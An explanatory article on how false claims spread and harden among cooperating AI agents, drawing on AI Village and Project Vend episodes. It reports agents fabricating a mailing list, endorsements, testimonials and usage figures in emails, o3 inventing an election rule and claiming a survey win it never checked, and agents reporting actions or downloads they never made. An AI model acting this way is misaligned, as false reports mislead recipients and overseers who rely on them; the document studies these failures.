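# Shared false beliefs and error reinforcement among cooperating AI agents

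## How one agent's error becomes a group's belief

When several AI agents work together for days or weeks, the whole group can come to repeat, store and act on one agent's false statement. In June 2025, four agents were organizing a public event in San Francisco when one of them referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, all four then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed.

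A shared false belief is a false claim that several agents in a group state, store or act on. As the agents reply to one another, they often also state the claim more firmly or exaggerate it, which is error reinforcement. "Belief" here describes behaviour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses words such as "planning" and "negotiating" in the same way, to describe patterns of outputs and their effects without implying understanding or intent.

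### What an agent is

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and using tools such as a browser, email or chat. Reid and colleagues divide the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

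In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes one turn of such a loop. A server sends the model a prompt, and the model replies in a fixed format that selects a tool, for example to click at certain coordinates or send a message to a group chat. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot of the agent's computer and includes it in the next prompt. The prompt also contains the organizers' instructions, the agent's memory file, recent chat messages from other agents, and the agent's latest actions and thoughts.

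Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only its prompt to go on. If another agent has invented a claim, that claim appears in the prompt in the same plain prose as a true report, a few lines from the model's own notes.

The memory file exists because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to consolidate, or write down what to keep from its recent history. The agent then starts a new session with that file in place of its earlier history. When the file grows too long, the agent writes a shorter version, which can leave out the doubt originally recorded with a claim. An agent can also ask a search tool a question, and another model then reads the old chat transcript and writes the answer.

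### The AI Village and Project Vend

Much of the field evidence comes from two deployments. One is the AI Village, which AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, and a Google account for email and documents, and all the agents share a group chat. The organizers post a goal and then rarely intervene, sending one to four steering messages in a typical week, according to Binksmith. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that between April and December 2025, 19 models from five companies worked on 16 goals, each for 20 to 80 hours. They raised money for charity, ran competing merchandise stores, recruited people for an experiment and tried to reduce global poverty.

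The Village began with four agents running two hours a day. By early 2026 it had 11 agents running four hours a day, and by June 2026 it had more than 15 agents. When Kozobarich described the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents running eight hours a day. Models from rival companies share the chat, and agents keep their memories from one goal to the next, so a false claim can persist after the task in which it arose. Until the summer of 2025, human visitors could also write in the chat. They helped the agents past obstacles, sent them on detours and occasionally trolled them, so the earliest episodes do not show how the agents behave without human influence.

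Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the other deployment, a small self-service shop in the AI company's San Francisco office. In spring 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, let one instance of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the workplace chat service Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesaler. Claudius worked without other agents in this first phase, so the shop is a useful record of the mistakes a single agent makes on its own. An AI manager joined it later in 2025.

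### Five steps from a mistake to a shared record

An error that spreads through a group of agents usually travels like this:

1. One agent states something false. Typically the statement is a hallucination, meaning a statement or remembered event that a model produces as fact without any basis. The mailing list came from o3, an OpenAI model that, as Tekofsky reports, habitually filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later lost track of the fact that the data was fake. Open intent is rare in the record. The Village team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the models' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so.

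2. Other agents read the statement as context. It reaches their prompts as a chat message, a document or even a file name; in the mailing-list case an empty file with the right name passed for evidence. Reid and colleagues point to free-form text as a risk factor here. A form with a blank field for the source would prompt a question, whereas a fluent sentence rarely shows what is missing from it.

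3. The other agents agree with the statement or repeat it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, whether or not they are right, drives much of this. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and in a group chat that habit extends to peers. Each repetition adds to the apparent support, which makes agreement more likely in the next reply. The result can be a false consensus, a stable state in which most agents in the group accept the same false claim.

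4. The claim enters memory files and shared documents. An agent that is still in the session can compare a claim with its own action log, and Kozobarich observed that agents often do catch mismatches at this point. After several rounds of summarizing, only the conclusion survives. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the Village's log page for the event, preserves an organizer's attempt to explain this to the agents: "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory".

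5. Later sessions inherit the claim as fact. An agent now finds it in its own notes, and finds its peers referring to it as well. These look like several confirmations, though all of them go back to one invention.

The last step leads back to the second, because an agent that has inherited a claim will mention it in the chat again. The claim gets harder to correct the longer this loop runs. At the start, one question about its source would be enough. By the end, somebody has to correct every memory file and document that mentions the claim, and a single uncorrected file can start it spreading again.

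Reid and colleagues name two parts of this process. A cascading reliability failure occurs when an agent accepts another's erroneous output as valid input. Shared-understanding drift occurs when the group's common records and conventions no longer match the facts, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. They classify the mailing list as a cascade that led to drift. The distinction is helpful because checking outputs at the handoff addresses the cascade, while drift calls for repeated comparison with something outside the group.

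### Errors made alone, in parallel and by transmission

Agents can end up with the same false claim for different reasons, and the final agreement does not reveal which reason applied.

Some errors arise in a single agent. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had hallucinated. It also reported a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. After a confused night in which it claimed to be human, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. This shows that a memory file can preserve an invention with no other agent involved. The remedies are changes to the individual agent, such as software that fills in the payment account from a fixed record, clearer prompts, or a better model. Anthropic thought such improvements would fix many of the shop's failures. They also help groups,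 since a more reliable agent gives other agents fewer false statements.

A parallel error is one that several copies of a model, or closely related models, make independently because their shared training gives them the same blind spots. Anthropic warned in its account of the shop that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

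Agents in the Village made something close to a parallel error in November 2025, when they emailed journalists and podcast hosts to promote a puzzle game they had built. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organizations had deployed the game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. Tekofsky found no earlier false claim that could have misled them all. The agents shared a chat, so they may have influenced one another, but the simplest explanation is that related models given the same promotional task made up similar claims. Adding more copies of the same model as checkers does little against this kind of error, and models with different training are more likely to help.

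In a transmitted error, one agent's statement changes what another agent states or does. The five-step path applies in full only to this kind of error, and the remedies act on the channel between agents. Reid and colleagues propose labelling each shared file with its creator and supporting evidence, having agents commit to an answer before they see anyone else's, and periodically checking key facts against an outside source. Mixing models helps less than one might expect. They point out that the claim spread even though the agents that chased the mailing list came from different companies.

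Cutting off communication between agents is the cleanest way to tell errors they make independently from errors they pass to one another. The Village team once ran this test, though on a useful behaviour rather than an error. In a contest to complete as many online games as possible, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the team repeated the contest without shared information, the agents stayed with whatever game they had landed on first, so the chat had caused the switching. A group that closes the channel to keep errors out also loses good advice like this.

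In a single episode, agents can both pass on an error and make similar errors independently. Over many emails in autumn 2025, a group of agents turned a charity's polite rejection into an endorsement. One agent's misreading had spread to the others, but Tekofsky judged that Sonnet 3.7 then independently added roughly the same embellishments as Haiku 4.5.

### What field evidence can show

In a field deployment, agents work with real tools, people or money, and there is no control group. Tekofsky describes the Village as "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Its logs can show which events happened, in what order and over how many days, but not how often such events happen in general or whether a different group of agents would have behaved the same way.

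Part of the difficulty is that each model has one instance in the Village, with one accumulated memory. During the merchandise contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misclick would be another software bug. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh instance would have developed the same pattern, which a single run cannot show. The group setting also makes it harder to tell what any one model can do, because strong models sometimes follow weak ones into mistakes. In the few trials where the team gave a Village goal to a single agent, that agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. Those trials were too few to show that groups add nothing, but they are a reason not to assume that more agents mean more scrutiny.

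The published cases are also a selected sample. Binksmith acknowledges that the team can publicize only a fraction of what the agents produce, and a vivid failure is more likely to get a blog post than a quiet correction. The team has since released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could count both failures and corrections, but even a complete count would describe only one history of one group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narratives on the Village's timeline, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors. The timeline lists attendance at the June 2025 event as about 25, while the recap lists 23. The dated chat messages are a better source than these summaries.

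The evidence may also be out of date. The best-known cases involve models from the first half of 2025, and Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, released late that year, had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. Kozobarich in effect replies that better models may improve individual work without improving how agents work together, because many Village failures arise between agents. Both can be right. If models invent less, a group has fewer false claims to spread, but it may be no better at catching the ones that remain.

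Field logs capture whether an agent keeps a wrong answer after someone corrects it, which controlled tests have largely missed. Reid and colleagues note that existing conformity benchmarks measure only how readily an agent switches to a wrong answer under pressure from others.

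## The contact list that did not exist, spring 2025

On May 16, 2025, the agents in the AI Village started on a goal they had chosen themselves, which was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They ran for two hours each weekday until the event on June 18. The 93-person mailing list came up near the end of the project, when the group consisted of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and o3 from OpenAI.

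They wrote the story, an interactive science fiction piece called *Resonance*, without much trouble. o3 was responsible for finding a venue, and it was inventing resources well before it mentioned a contact list. It began the search with a budget that nobody had given it, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. Binksmith, the founder of AI Digest, put the budget at $2,000 in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. The agents ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets by wheelchair access and audiovisual equipment, but o3 emailed only one venue in 26 days. Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with another until it learned that the venue cost $7,500. When the agents decided to phone a library, o3 insisted that it could make the call, although none of them had a phone or a voice.

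### Four days of searching

On June 10 Binksmith told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a public park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Sonnet 3.7 made a sign-up form and began promoting the event on Twitter. o3 then referred to a mailing list of 93 people and a "personal alumni slack", neither of which existed, and told Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet 3.7 took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Anyone who looked for the list could now find a file whose title and number matched o3's description.

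All four agents joined the search. According to AI Digest, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, which people use to check that two copies are identical. Quoting one implies that the agent has the file, and a reader without the file cannot tell a real hash from random characters.

Several people in the chat repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. By June 13, when Binksmith wrote to correct them, the claim had become that the sign-up form had received responses that somebody then lost. This was more plausible than a list with no source, because the form was real and was meant to collect names.

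Some of the agents then made the list they could not find. Opus 4 searched its own mailbox to "rebuild" it and collected the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet 3.7 did much the same, with three venue contacts as well, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. Because these files contained real addresses, an agent that opened one a week later would have had less reason for doubt than one that opened the empty file.

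After four days the agents accepted that the list had never existed. On June 16 Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight responses from people who had signed up while the agents searched for 93 others. It asked two of them to help run the event, and both said yes, although a volunteer named Larissa Schiavo had already answered a tweet from Sonnet 3.7.

The timeline dates the discovery of the hallucination to June 3, a week before the venue hunt ended, but AI Village places the whole episode after the hunt. The later dating fits better because Binksmith's message is stamped June 13 and the agents had their volunteer by June 16. It also leaves room for four working days. A language model wrote the timeline's entries, which may explain the error.

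Tekofsky estimates that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. At two hours a day, that is about four days, or a sixth of the project's 48 hours of running time. The imaginary budget may have wasted more time. Binksmith estimated that the agents spent around 14 days looking for a venue, though their trouble using websites and venues not replying also slowed them down.

### What a record of a search can prove

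Kozobarich recounts what sounds like the same incident. Agents hallucinated a document and searched for it for a day. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents took the correction for gaslighting. An agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the others had at that point chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

Both accounts involve an imaginary document, a search and a human denial, but the contact list episode lasted four days rather than one, and its agents finally conceded that the list did not exist. Kozobarich neither names the document nor dates the search. The history is weak evidence too. It was written by Opus 4.5 (Claude Code), a command-line agent that produced more than ten historical documents in a single day. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* gives the agent's arrival as January 26, 2026, so it could have known about events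 in 2025 only from records. In summarizing them, it could easily have shortened four days to one or replaced a reluctant concession with defiance.

Agents in the Village also referred to other documents that did not exist. During the same event project, the model o4-mini said on its first day that the story draft ran to about 4,500 words, though it had not opened one. AI Digest's *o4 mini* records the model's admission, after pointed questions from Binksmith, that its searches had found no single master draft. That case ended in an apology, so it matches Kozobarich's story no better. It is unclear from the sources whether the contact list and the denied document are one event, and it is safer to count them as two.

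In Kozobarich's incident, the agents defended their belief by pointing to logs showing that they had searched for the document and discussed whether it was real. She objects that the logs proved only that the search had taken place. An entry such as "searched the shared drive for the list, no result" records an action and its outcome. It mentions the list only as the thing the agent was looking for, and the agent took that description from the claim in question. Ten such entries are no better evidence that the list exists than one, because the description in all of them comes from that claim.

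People treat effort as indirect evidence, often with reason. If four colleagues spend a week hunting for a file, at least one of them has probably seen it. In the Village, none of the agents had seen the contact list. Evidence that it existed would have had to come from traces of it, such as an email to one of the 93 people, a record of who uploaded the file, or responses in the form.

Each failed search was some evidence that the list did not exist, but it counted for little because searches in the Village often failed for other reasons. The mail program's search box cut off Gemini 2.5 Pro's queries, o3 shared truncated links that led to error pages, and the agents kept getting logged out of their accounts. An agent used to such problems could mistake an empty result for another technical fault.

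### How o3 came to lead

By the time of the search, o3 was in the habit of assigning work, though nobody had put it in charge. Binksmith recalled that the agents were probably discussing their roles when o3 named itself operations lead, and that it then expanded the title to leader of the Village.

Two habits help explain why o3's inventions were so frequent and so persuasive. Tekofsky calls one placeholder expansion. When the team gave o3 a fresh memory file and asked it to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. In a similar trial, the team asked it to build a personal website, and it invented a person, Alex Doe, to put on it. Tekofsky suspected that o3 lost track of which data was made up when it compressed its memory file. In a comparison with the other models in the Village, only o3 had this habit, and its placeholders were unusually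 plausible. Nobody has shown that the number 93 began this way, and AI Village could find no apparent reason for it.

o3's other habit was to present itself as the owner or coordinator of whatever was at hand. It claimed the phone the team was to rely on for calling venues, and later Opus 4's account on a survey website. When the agents were supposed to test themselves on benchmarks, o3 took charge of the tracking document and logged everyone else's progress instead of doing the tasks.

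Around the time of the event, human visitors urged the agents to hold an election. Sonnet 3.7 voted to keep o3 as leader, and Opus 4 voted for a new one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck in a computer session and missed the vote. o3 then announced that a missing vote counted for the incumbent under the stated rules, although no rules had been stated. It also wrote a list of pros and cons to support staying on.

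The visitors next suggested asking the public, and the agents put the question in the event's feedback survey. o3 reported that it had won, though it had not opened the responses. Sonnet 3.7 did open them, and Tekofsky reports that 9 of the 13 votes went against o3. The breakdown in AI Digest's *Holiday* makes this result slightly less harsh, since the nine respondents had asked for rotating leadership and the rest had split their votes among individual agents. o3 gave up the post and drew up the rotation calendar itself, with Sonnet 3.7 leading from June 24, followed by Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and finally o3.

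It is unclear whether o3 was trying to hold on to power. Binksmith thought the invented rule might be another case of o3 making up something that sounded businesslike. Nathan Labenz, who was interviewing him, thought the unchecked survey result was too convenient to be an accident. Either way, the other agents received a false statement from the agent assigning their tasks.

### Deference or ordinary agreement

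A group may accept a false claim out of deference to the leader who makes it, or because its members are agreeable and accept almost anything a colleague tells them. A different leader will help with deference, but an agreeable group has to change how it checks claims, whoever leads.

AI Digest's *o3* counts the requests between o3 and other agents over its time in the Village, and the counts suggest that agreeableness was the larger factor. The others agreed to 96% of o3's 192 requests and followed through on 71%. o3 agreed to all 51 of theirs and followed through on 82%. So the others were no more compliant with o3 than it was with them, but o3 made nearly four times as many requests as it received. These figures cover tasks rather than factual claims, and they include months in which o3 no longer held the title. Still, they are consistent with a group in which nearly every agent says yes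 and the one that talks most about what needs doing sets the direction.

The election is consistent with this. Sonnet 3.7 had voted for o3, and it also exposed the false survey result by opening the responses. Neither Claude agent relied on the imaginary phone. Opus 4 recognized that it could not make the call, and Sonnet 3.7 asked the organizers to make it. In both cases the agents could quickly check what was true. They had no such check for the contact list, because a missing file could always be somewhere else.

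Rank probably did matter at one step, when o3 gave Sonnet 3.7 an order that assumed the list existed and Sonnet 3.7 carried out the order as it understood it. An agent has less occasion to ask where a claim comes from when the claim comes as part of a task, because it is already busy carrying out the task.

A week after the event, when Sonnet 3.7 was due to be in charge under the new calendar, o3 made up something similar, but no one acted on it. A visitor was promoting a scheme for organizing the agents' work around categories such as mind, body and voice. o3 claimed that the team had been tracking such metrics since March and had improved its speed by 18%, although the Village had opened only in April. When visitors pressed it, o3 admitted that the document behind this claim existed only in its private drafts, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 confirmed that they had never seen it in the shared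 drive. The new calendar may have helped, but the more obvious difference is that someone asked for the document before anyone had started to work from it.

### Gemini's broken screens

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave and received instructions about equally often in the Village, so deference to a leader is unlikely to explain why its claims spread. It repeatedly reported that the interfaces it used were broken, and according to Tekofsky these reports led other agents to doubt their own computers.

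The belief may have started from a real fault. In late June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro's browser stopped registering clicks. According to the timeline, the agent investigated from the command line for several days, switched off a graphics setting and got the browser working again. During the merchandise contest that followed, it spent two weeks convinced that further faults had trapped it and published a plea for help, but Tekofsky writes that this time it was just misclicking.

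By early September several agents were cataloguing supposed platform bugs when they should have been holding a debate tournament. AI Digest reports that 48% of the bugs could not be reproduced. About half could be, which made the belief harder to correct than the contact list. The platform did fail at times, but the agents blamed it too often. The belief also need not have spread from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. All the models of that period handled graphical interfaces badly, and each could have blamed the platform instead of itself. Later that month, in a week that the organizers devoted to overcoming recurring problems, o3 named its own tendency to blame external bugs. It asked its colleagues to help by asking whether anyone else could reproduce the problem.

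### A scavenger hunt for the whole planet

In August 2025 the agents talked one another into a mistake that did not begin with a false statement. They were discussing how to use a tool for asking humans to do things in the physical world. Opus 4 proposed a collective artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a more feasible scavenger hunt. Kozobarich reports that the agents then began adding to the hunt and praising one another's additions in terms such as "exceptionally well-conceived". Within five minutes it had become the Global Data Mosaic, with time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensor readings, surveys of public infrastructure and a launch that followed the sun across 24 time zones. o3 started on a flowchart and planned an analytics dashboard.

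Each addition made some sense given the one before, and Kozobarich blames the accumulation. Asking for a source would not have stopped it, because no single message was false in the way that the claim about the list was. The group had misjudged what it could carry out, and the praise rewarded only additions. Correcting the misjudgment would have taken an agent willing to count the available hours and helpers.

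The agents tried to build a small part of the project but could not share a form. o3 created the form to collect photographs and readings of temperature, noise and air quality, tested the link and found that it worked. The other agents checked the link independently, got error pages and correctly reported that it failed. By AI Digest's account, they concluded that Google's servers were broken. More likely, o3 kept copying the address of the editing page, or the form's permissions were wrong. It took two days and a human visitor's help to find the right link.

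### What the group got right, and what changed

The event that the contact list was supposed to supply with guests did take place. Twenty-three people came to Dolores Park, Schiavo read the story aloud, the audience voted on how it should continue, and Opus 4 rewrote a defective slide during the performance. People had helped a great deal. Binksmith ended the venue hunt, and visitors taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. Still, the agents had written the story, set up the form and found the volunteer.

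The shared chat through which the false list spread also helped the agents in the later games contest. AI Village thinks the search for a venue would have gone better with one of the Claude agents in charge. On that view, the choice of leader was more to blame than the chat.

o3 gave up its title in June, after the survey, but it stayed in the chat and kept making claims there. The human organizers removed it at the end of November 2025, more than five months after the search for the list. By then, according to Tekofsky, it had repeatedly spread hallucinated information for months.

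Tekofsky reports that the agents of late 2025 were generally more truthful than those of the spring and stayed on task longer. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 did not invent resources. Gemini 3 Pro worked through setbacks without expressing distress, although during a chess game it seemed to hallucinate a human operator who was slowing down and needed coffee.

The evidence from 2026 on how groups of newer agents handle a shared mistake is mixed. AI Digest describes agents that still repeatedly took websites to be broken when they were using them incorrectly. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the outside observer floomf2653, describes Opus 4.5 wondering in August whether somebody had hacked it, because it did not remember messages it had sent. In February the whole Village believed that only an organization's administrators could switch on GitHub Pages, a service that publishes websites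 from stored code, when in fact whoever created a project could do it. According to AI Digest, after Binksmith confirmed this in a comment, Claude Opus 4.6 immediately published the agents' handbook and spent several hours removing the error from 18 of its files.

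## A rejection that became an endorsement, autumn 2025

In late October 2025 the agents in the AI Village came to believe another false claim. Two of them had emails that contradicted it, whereas none of the agents that searched for the contact list had a document that could show whether it existed.

On October 20 the organizers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a benefits screener, a web page that helps people see which public programs they may qualify for. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the screener covered six countries and more than 15 programs. The agents planned to announce it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked their connection. On October 28 Gemini 2.5 Pro told the group to email charities instead, and by the end of the day the agents had contacted more than 50 organizations. Only Heifer International,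 an anti-poverty charity, gave them a real answer, and it said no.

### From "declined" to "deploying globally"

Tekofsky reports that Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each heard from a different Heifer representative and that both replies were explicit rejections. Heifer said it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Kozobarich thinks the rejection was probably automated, in which case nobody at the charity may have opened the screener.

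Opus 4.1 understood its email. Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that Heifer had declined, then added that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the screener but had also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already use or approve of a product. Heifer had declined the screener but had not validated it, and only the false claim of validation was useful in an email asking for support.

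The agents put the claim into dozens of emails to other organizations. Tekofsky does not date the individual messages, so the table follows her order.

| Agent | What it wrote about Heifer | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, in the group chat | Heifer declined the screener but "validated" it | Its own rejection email |
| Sonnet 4.5, in emails | Heifer found the screener "valuable" and tested its loading speed; in one version a Senior Director did the testing | o3 had tested the loading speed |
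| Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the screener, and one or two more charities were joining | Sonnet 4.5's claim |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Much the same as Haiku 4.5, plus praise for the screener's potential in addiction recovery programs | Sonnet 4.5's claim |
| Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated the screener and was "deploying globally" | Its own rejection email and Sonnet 4.5's claim |

GPT-5 sent only seven emails and followed the same pattern. Tekofsky suspects it would have gone further if it had sent dozens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were truthful. By the end of the campaign, Kozobarich reports, agents were telling prospects that Heifer's teams used the screener to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%, although AI Digest's summary records no users.

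Sonnet 4.5's claim about loading speed shows how a false endorsement can acquire convincing detail. The test was real, but it was run by o3, a member of the team promoting the screener. Crediting it to Heifer made an internal check look like an outside review. Because the emails went to different organizations, each recipient saw only one version and could not notice that the story had grown from one email to the next.

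Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the campaign summary on the Village's timeline, which states that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". This is the misreading that started the chain. The model may have copied it from the chat logs or drawn the same wrong inference independently. Either way, anyone who checked the emails against the timeline would have found partial support for the emails' claims.

Tekofsky counts about 300 emails that the Claude agents tried to send in this campaign and the next one. Most contained factual errors, but only a few dozen emails reached a person because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The organizers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

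### Why conclusions outlast doubts

At each consolidation, a Village agent decides which events, decisions and file changes to add to its memory file, and it can still check a new note against its action log. When it later shortens a file that has grown too long, it usually works from its own earlier sentences. If it drops a qualification then, the agent can recover it only by searching the old transcripts, and nothing in the shorter file shows that a search is needed.

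Doubts are easier to lose than conclusions when people and models write notes. An agent keeps notes in order to act on them, and it can put "Heifer validated the tool" straight into its next email, but not "I am inferring this from a polite refusal." The doubt is also usually a separate clause, so the sentence is still complete without it, whereas the doubt makes no sense without the claim. If an agent drops the claim from memory, a colleague's message may bring it back, but agents seldom repeat one another's reservations.

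Here is an invented illustration, with a note about a food bank that goes through three consolidations:

- Original note: "The food bank's site lists Saturday hours, but the page is from 2023 and the current one would not load. Probably open. Email them before telling volunteers."
- After the first consolidation: "Food bank probably open Saturdays (old page). Email to confirm."
- After the second: "Food bank open Saturdays. Confirmation email sent."
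- After the third: "Food bank open Saturdays, confirmed."

The food bank never answered the agent's email. The first rewrite had turned most of the doubt into a task, and the task looked finished once the agent sent the email. By the third version, the agent was treating its request for confirmation as if it were confirmation. Each rewrite looks like a reasonable edit of the one before, but a colleague who asks about Saturday will get a definite answer that the food bank never confirmed.

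Kozobarich observes the same tendency in the Village, where agents inherit notes such as "I verified before reporting" without any record of what they verified. Opus 4.5 described its own case: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." Kozobarich's observation comes from following the Village's daily runs, and she does not count how often this happens.

Emphasis can also affect what an agent stores in memory. On November 26 a stranger sent Opus 4.5 a couplet by Yeats and told it that remembering the lines was of the utmost importance, without saying why. The agent added a section for them to its memory file and marked it "CRITICAL".

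The agents treated the Heifer claim similarly. According to Kozobarich, they recorded the supposed validation in memory as an essential element of all future outreach. That made it an instruction, which an agent may be less likely to question than an observation because the obvious thing to check is whether it has carried the instruction out.

### A correct note that nobody used

Lost doubts do not explain what Opus 4.1 did, because its memory file, which was part of every prompt it received, included a note of the rejection. Tekofsky found that the file's only other content on the subject was Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. She calls this doublethink, holding two contradictory beliefs without noticing the contradiction.

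At first the two notes may not have looked contradictory, since "declined" and "validated" can both be true of a charity that likes a tool but turns it down. But an organization that had refused the screener could not be "deploying globally." The prompt from which the agent wrote the emails contained the information it needed to reject that claim, so better compression would not have helped. The agent needed something to make it compare the sentence it was writing with the note about the rejection.

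An experiment on written records suggests the same thing. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, put 20 agents on a simulated grid where they gathered food, reproduced and died after at most 100 time steps. They could leave written notes, which the paper calls artifacts, and these could remain after their writers died. In the standard version, agents could read, edit and exchange the notes. In another, they could write notes but never see them afterwards. Each version ran five times.

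Agents that could not read the notes wrote fewer of them, 3.29 each compared with 5.31, and rarely built on what others had written. Language models labelled the logs, and their labels showed less collective memory and less division of labour in these populations than in any other condition.

Yet the populations without readable notes survived longest, for 2,251 time steps on average against 1,671, which the paper attributes to the lighter mental load on each agent. Showing agents their last 20 steps instead of only the current one didn't help either. Those populations lasted 755 steps on average, and their agents wrote 2.84 notes each. All the agents ran on the same mid-sized model, so a stronger model might make better use of a longer history.

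The parallel with the Village is loose, because agents in the experiment could not read the notes and Village agents can. Kozobarich finds that Village agents mostly don't. They write onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them, and they record lessons they later relearn. A tool for searching the Village's history has done little to change this.

Reuse can spread false records as well as true ones. In *TerraLingua*, one agent posted a note warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and clear its own path. In the Heifer case, the agents reused the false note dozens of times but not the true one. Whether a memory file helps depends on which entries an agent consults when it writes.

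### Emails that drifted without a planted claim

The agents' next campaign helps show how much of the Heifer story depended on Sonnet 4.5's message. In November they built a daily word puzzle and promoted it with more than 120 emails, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*. This time, no agent announced a false endorsement beforehand the way Sonnet 4.5 had in October.

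Most of the agents' emails were accurate at first. The exception was Sonnet 4.5, which told the Wanderbots channel from the start that it had been following the channel "for years". Tekofsky found that the other agents' emails began to depart from fact after about five to ten messages. These agents eventually invented the users and testimonials described earlier, and Sonnet 3.7 added made-up engagement figures. Its reasoning at that point identified only the kind of claim to include: "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

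Tekofsky does not explain why the drift began when it did. Sending an email through a web page takes an agent several actions, so five to ten emails may fill much of a 40-action session. If so, the drift may have begun around the first consolidation, when the agent stopped seeing its original information and began working from a summary. Or each agent may have based each new email on its last one, with a reason to make it more persuasive and none to tone it down.

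Haiku 4.5's claim about healthcare organizations may have had some basis in fact, since the timeline gives a 29% click-through rate from such organizations. If that figure is right, the agent reported clicks as adoption, much as other agents had reported a refusal as a review. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary too, and the figure may be no more reliable than the emails.

The comparison suggests that these agents would have exaggerated in October on their own. The chat supplied the particular claim. Opus 4.1 had read its rejection correctly, and it had no reason to think that Sonnet 4.5 was mistaken about a separate reply from the same charity. Without the chat, it would probably have embellished its emails with something else. Muting the chat might have kept Heifer's name out of most of the emails, but it would not have made them honest. Checking each outgoing claim against its source would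 have caught both the false claims agents picked up from the chat and the ones they made up themselves.

This comparison is rough, however, because the same agents ran both campaigns and shared a chat throughout. They also carried their memories from one goal to the next, so the October note that outreach should include social proof may have influenced the puzzle emails. A proper test would have fresh copies of the agents, each working alone, write to charities with and without Sonnet 4.5's message.

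### Did the agents mean to deceive?

Tekofsky found no statement of intent to lie or exaggerate in the reasoning behind the Heifer emails. In her account of the campaign, which AI Village published on November 21, she wrote that the team had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing a "smoking gun", a case in which an agent says it will lie and then does.

The false claims led the team to the more systematic review, which found 64 cases among 109,000 reasoning summaries in which agents stated an intent to fabricate. Ordinary viewing had missed these cases. According to Tekofsky, the agents had reported fake web addresses or actions they never took.

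Sixty-four in 109,000, or about one in 1,700, is best read as a minimum for stated intent, because the review relied on summaries, which can omit a sentence about intent. It is not the share of false claims that were deliberate, since the 109,000 summaries cover the agents' work in general, including steps in which an agent had nothing to lie about. Nor does it show that the other false claims were honest mistakes.

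Agents also make up results when no other agent has misled them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents ordinary instructions for tasks they sometimes could not complete. The agents often guessed, simulated an outcome or switched to another source of information without mentioning it, then confidently reported a result. Several models created a file themselves and passed it off as a successful download. The users had not encouraged any of this. The paper calls it deception because of what the agents did, which leaves open whether they intended to deceive.

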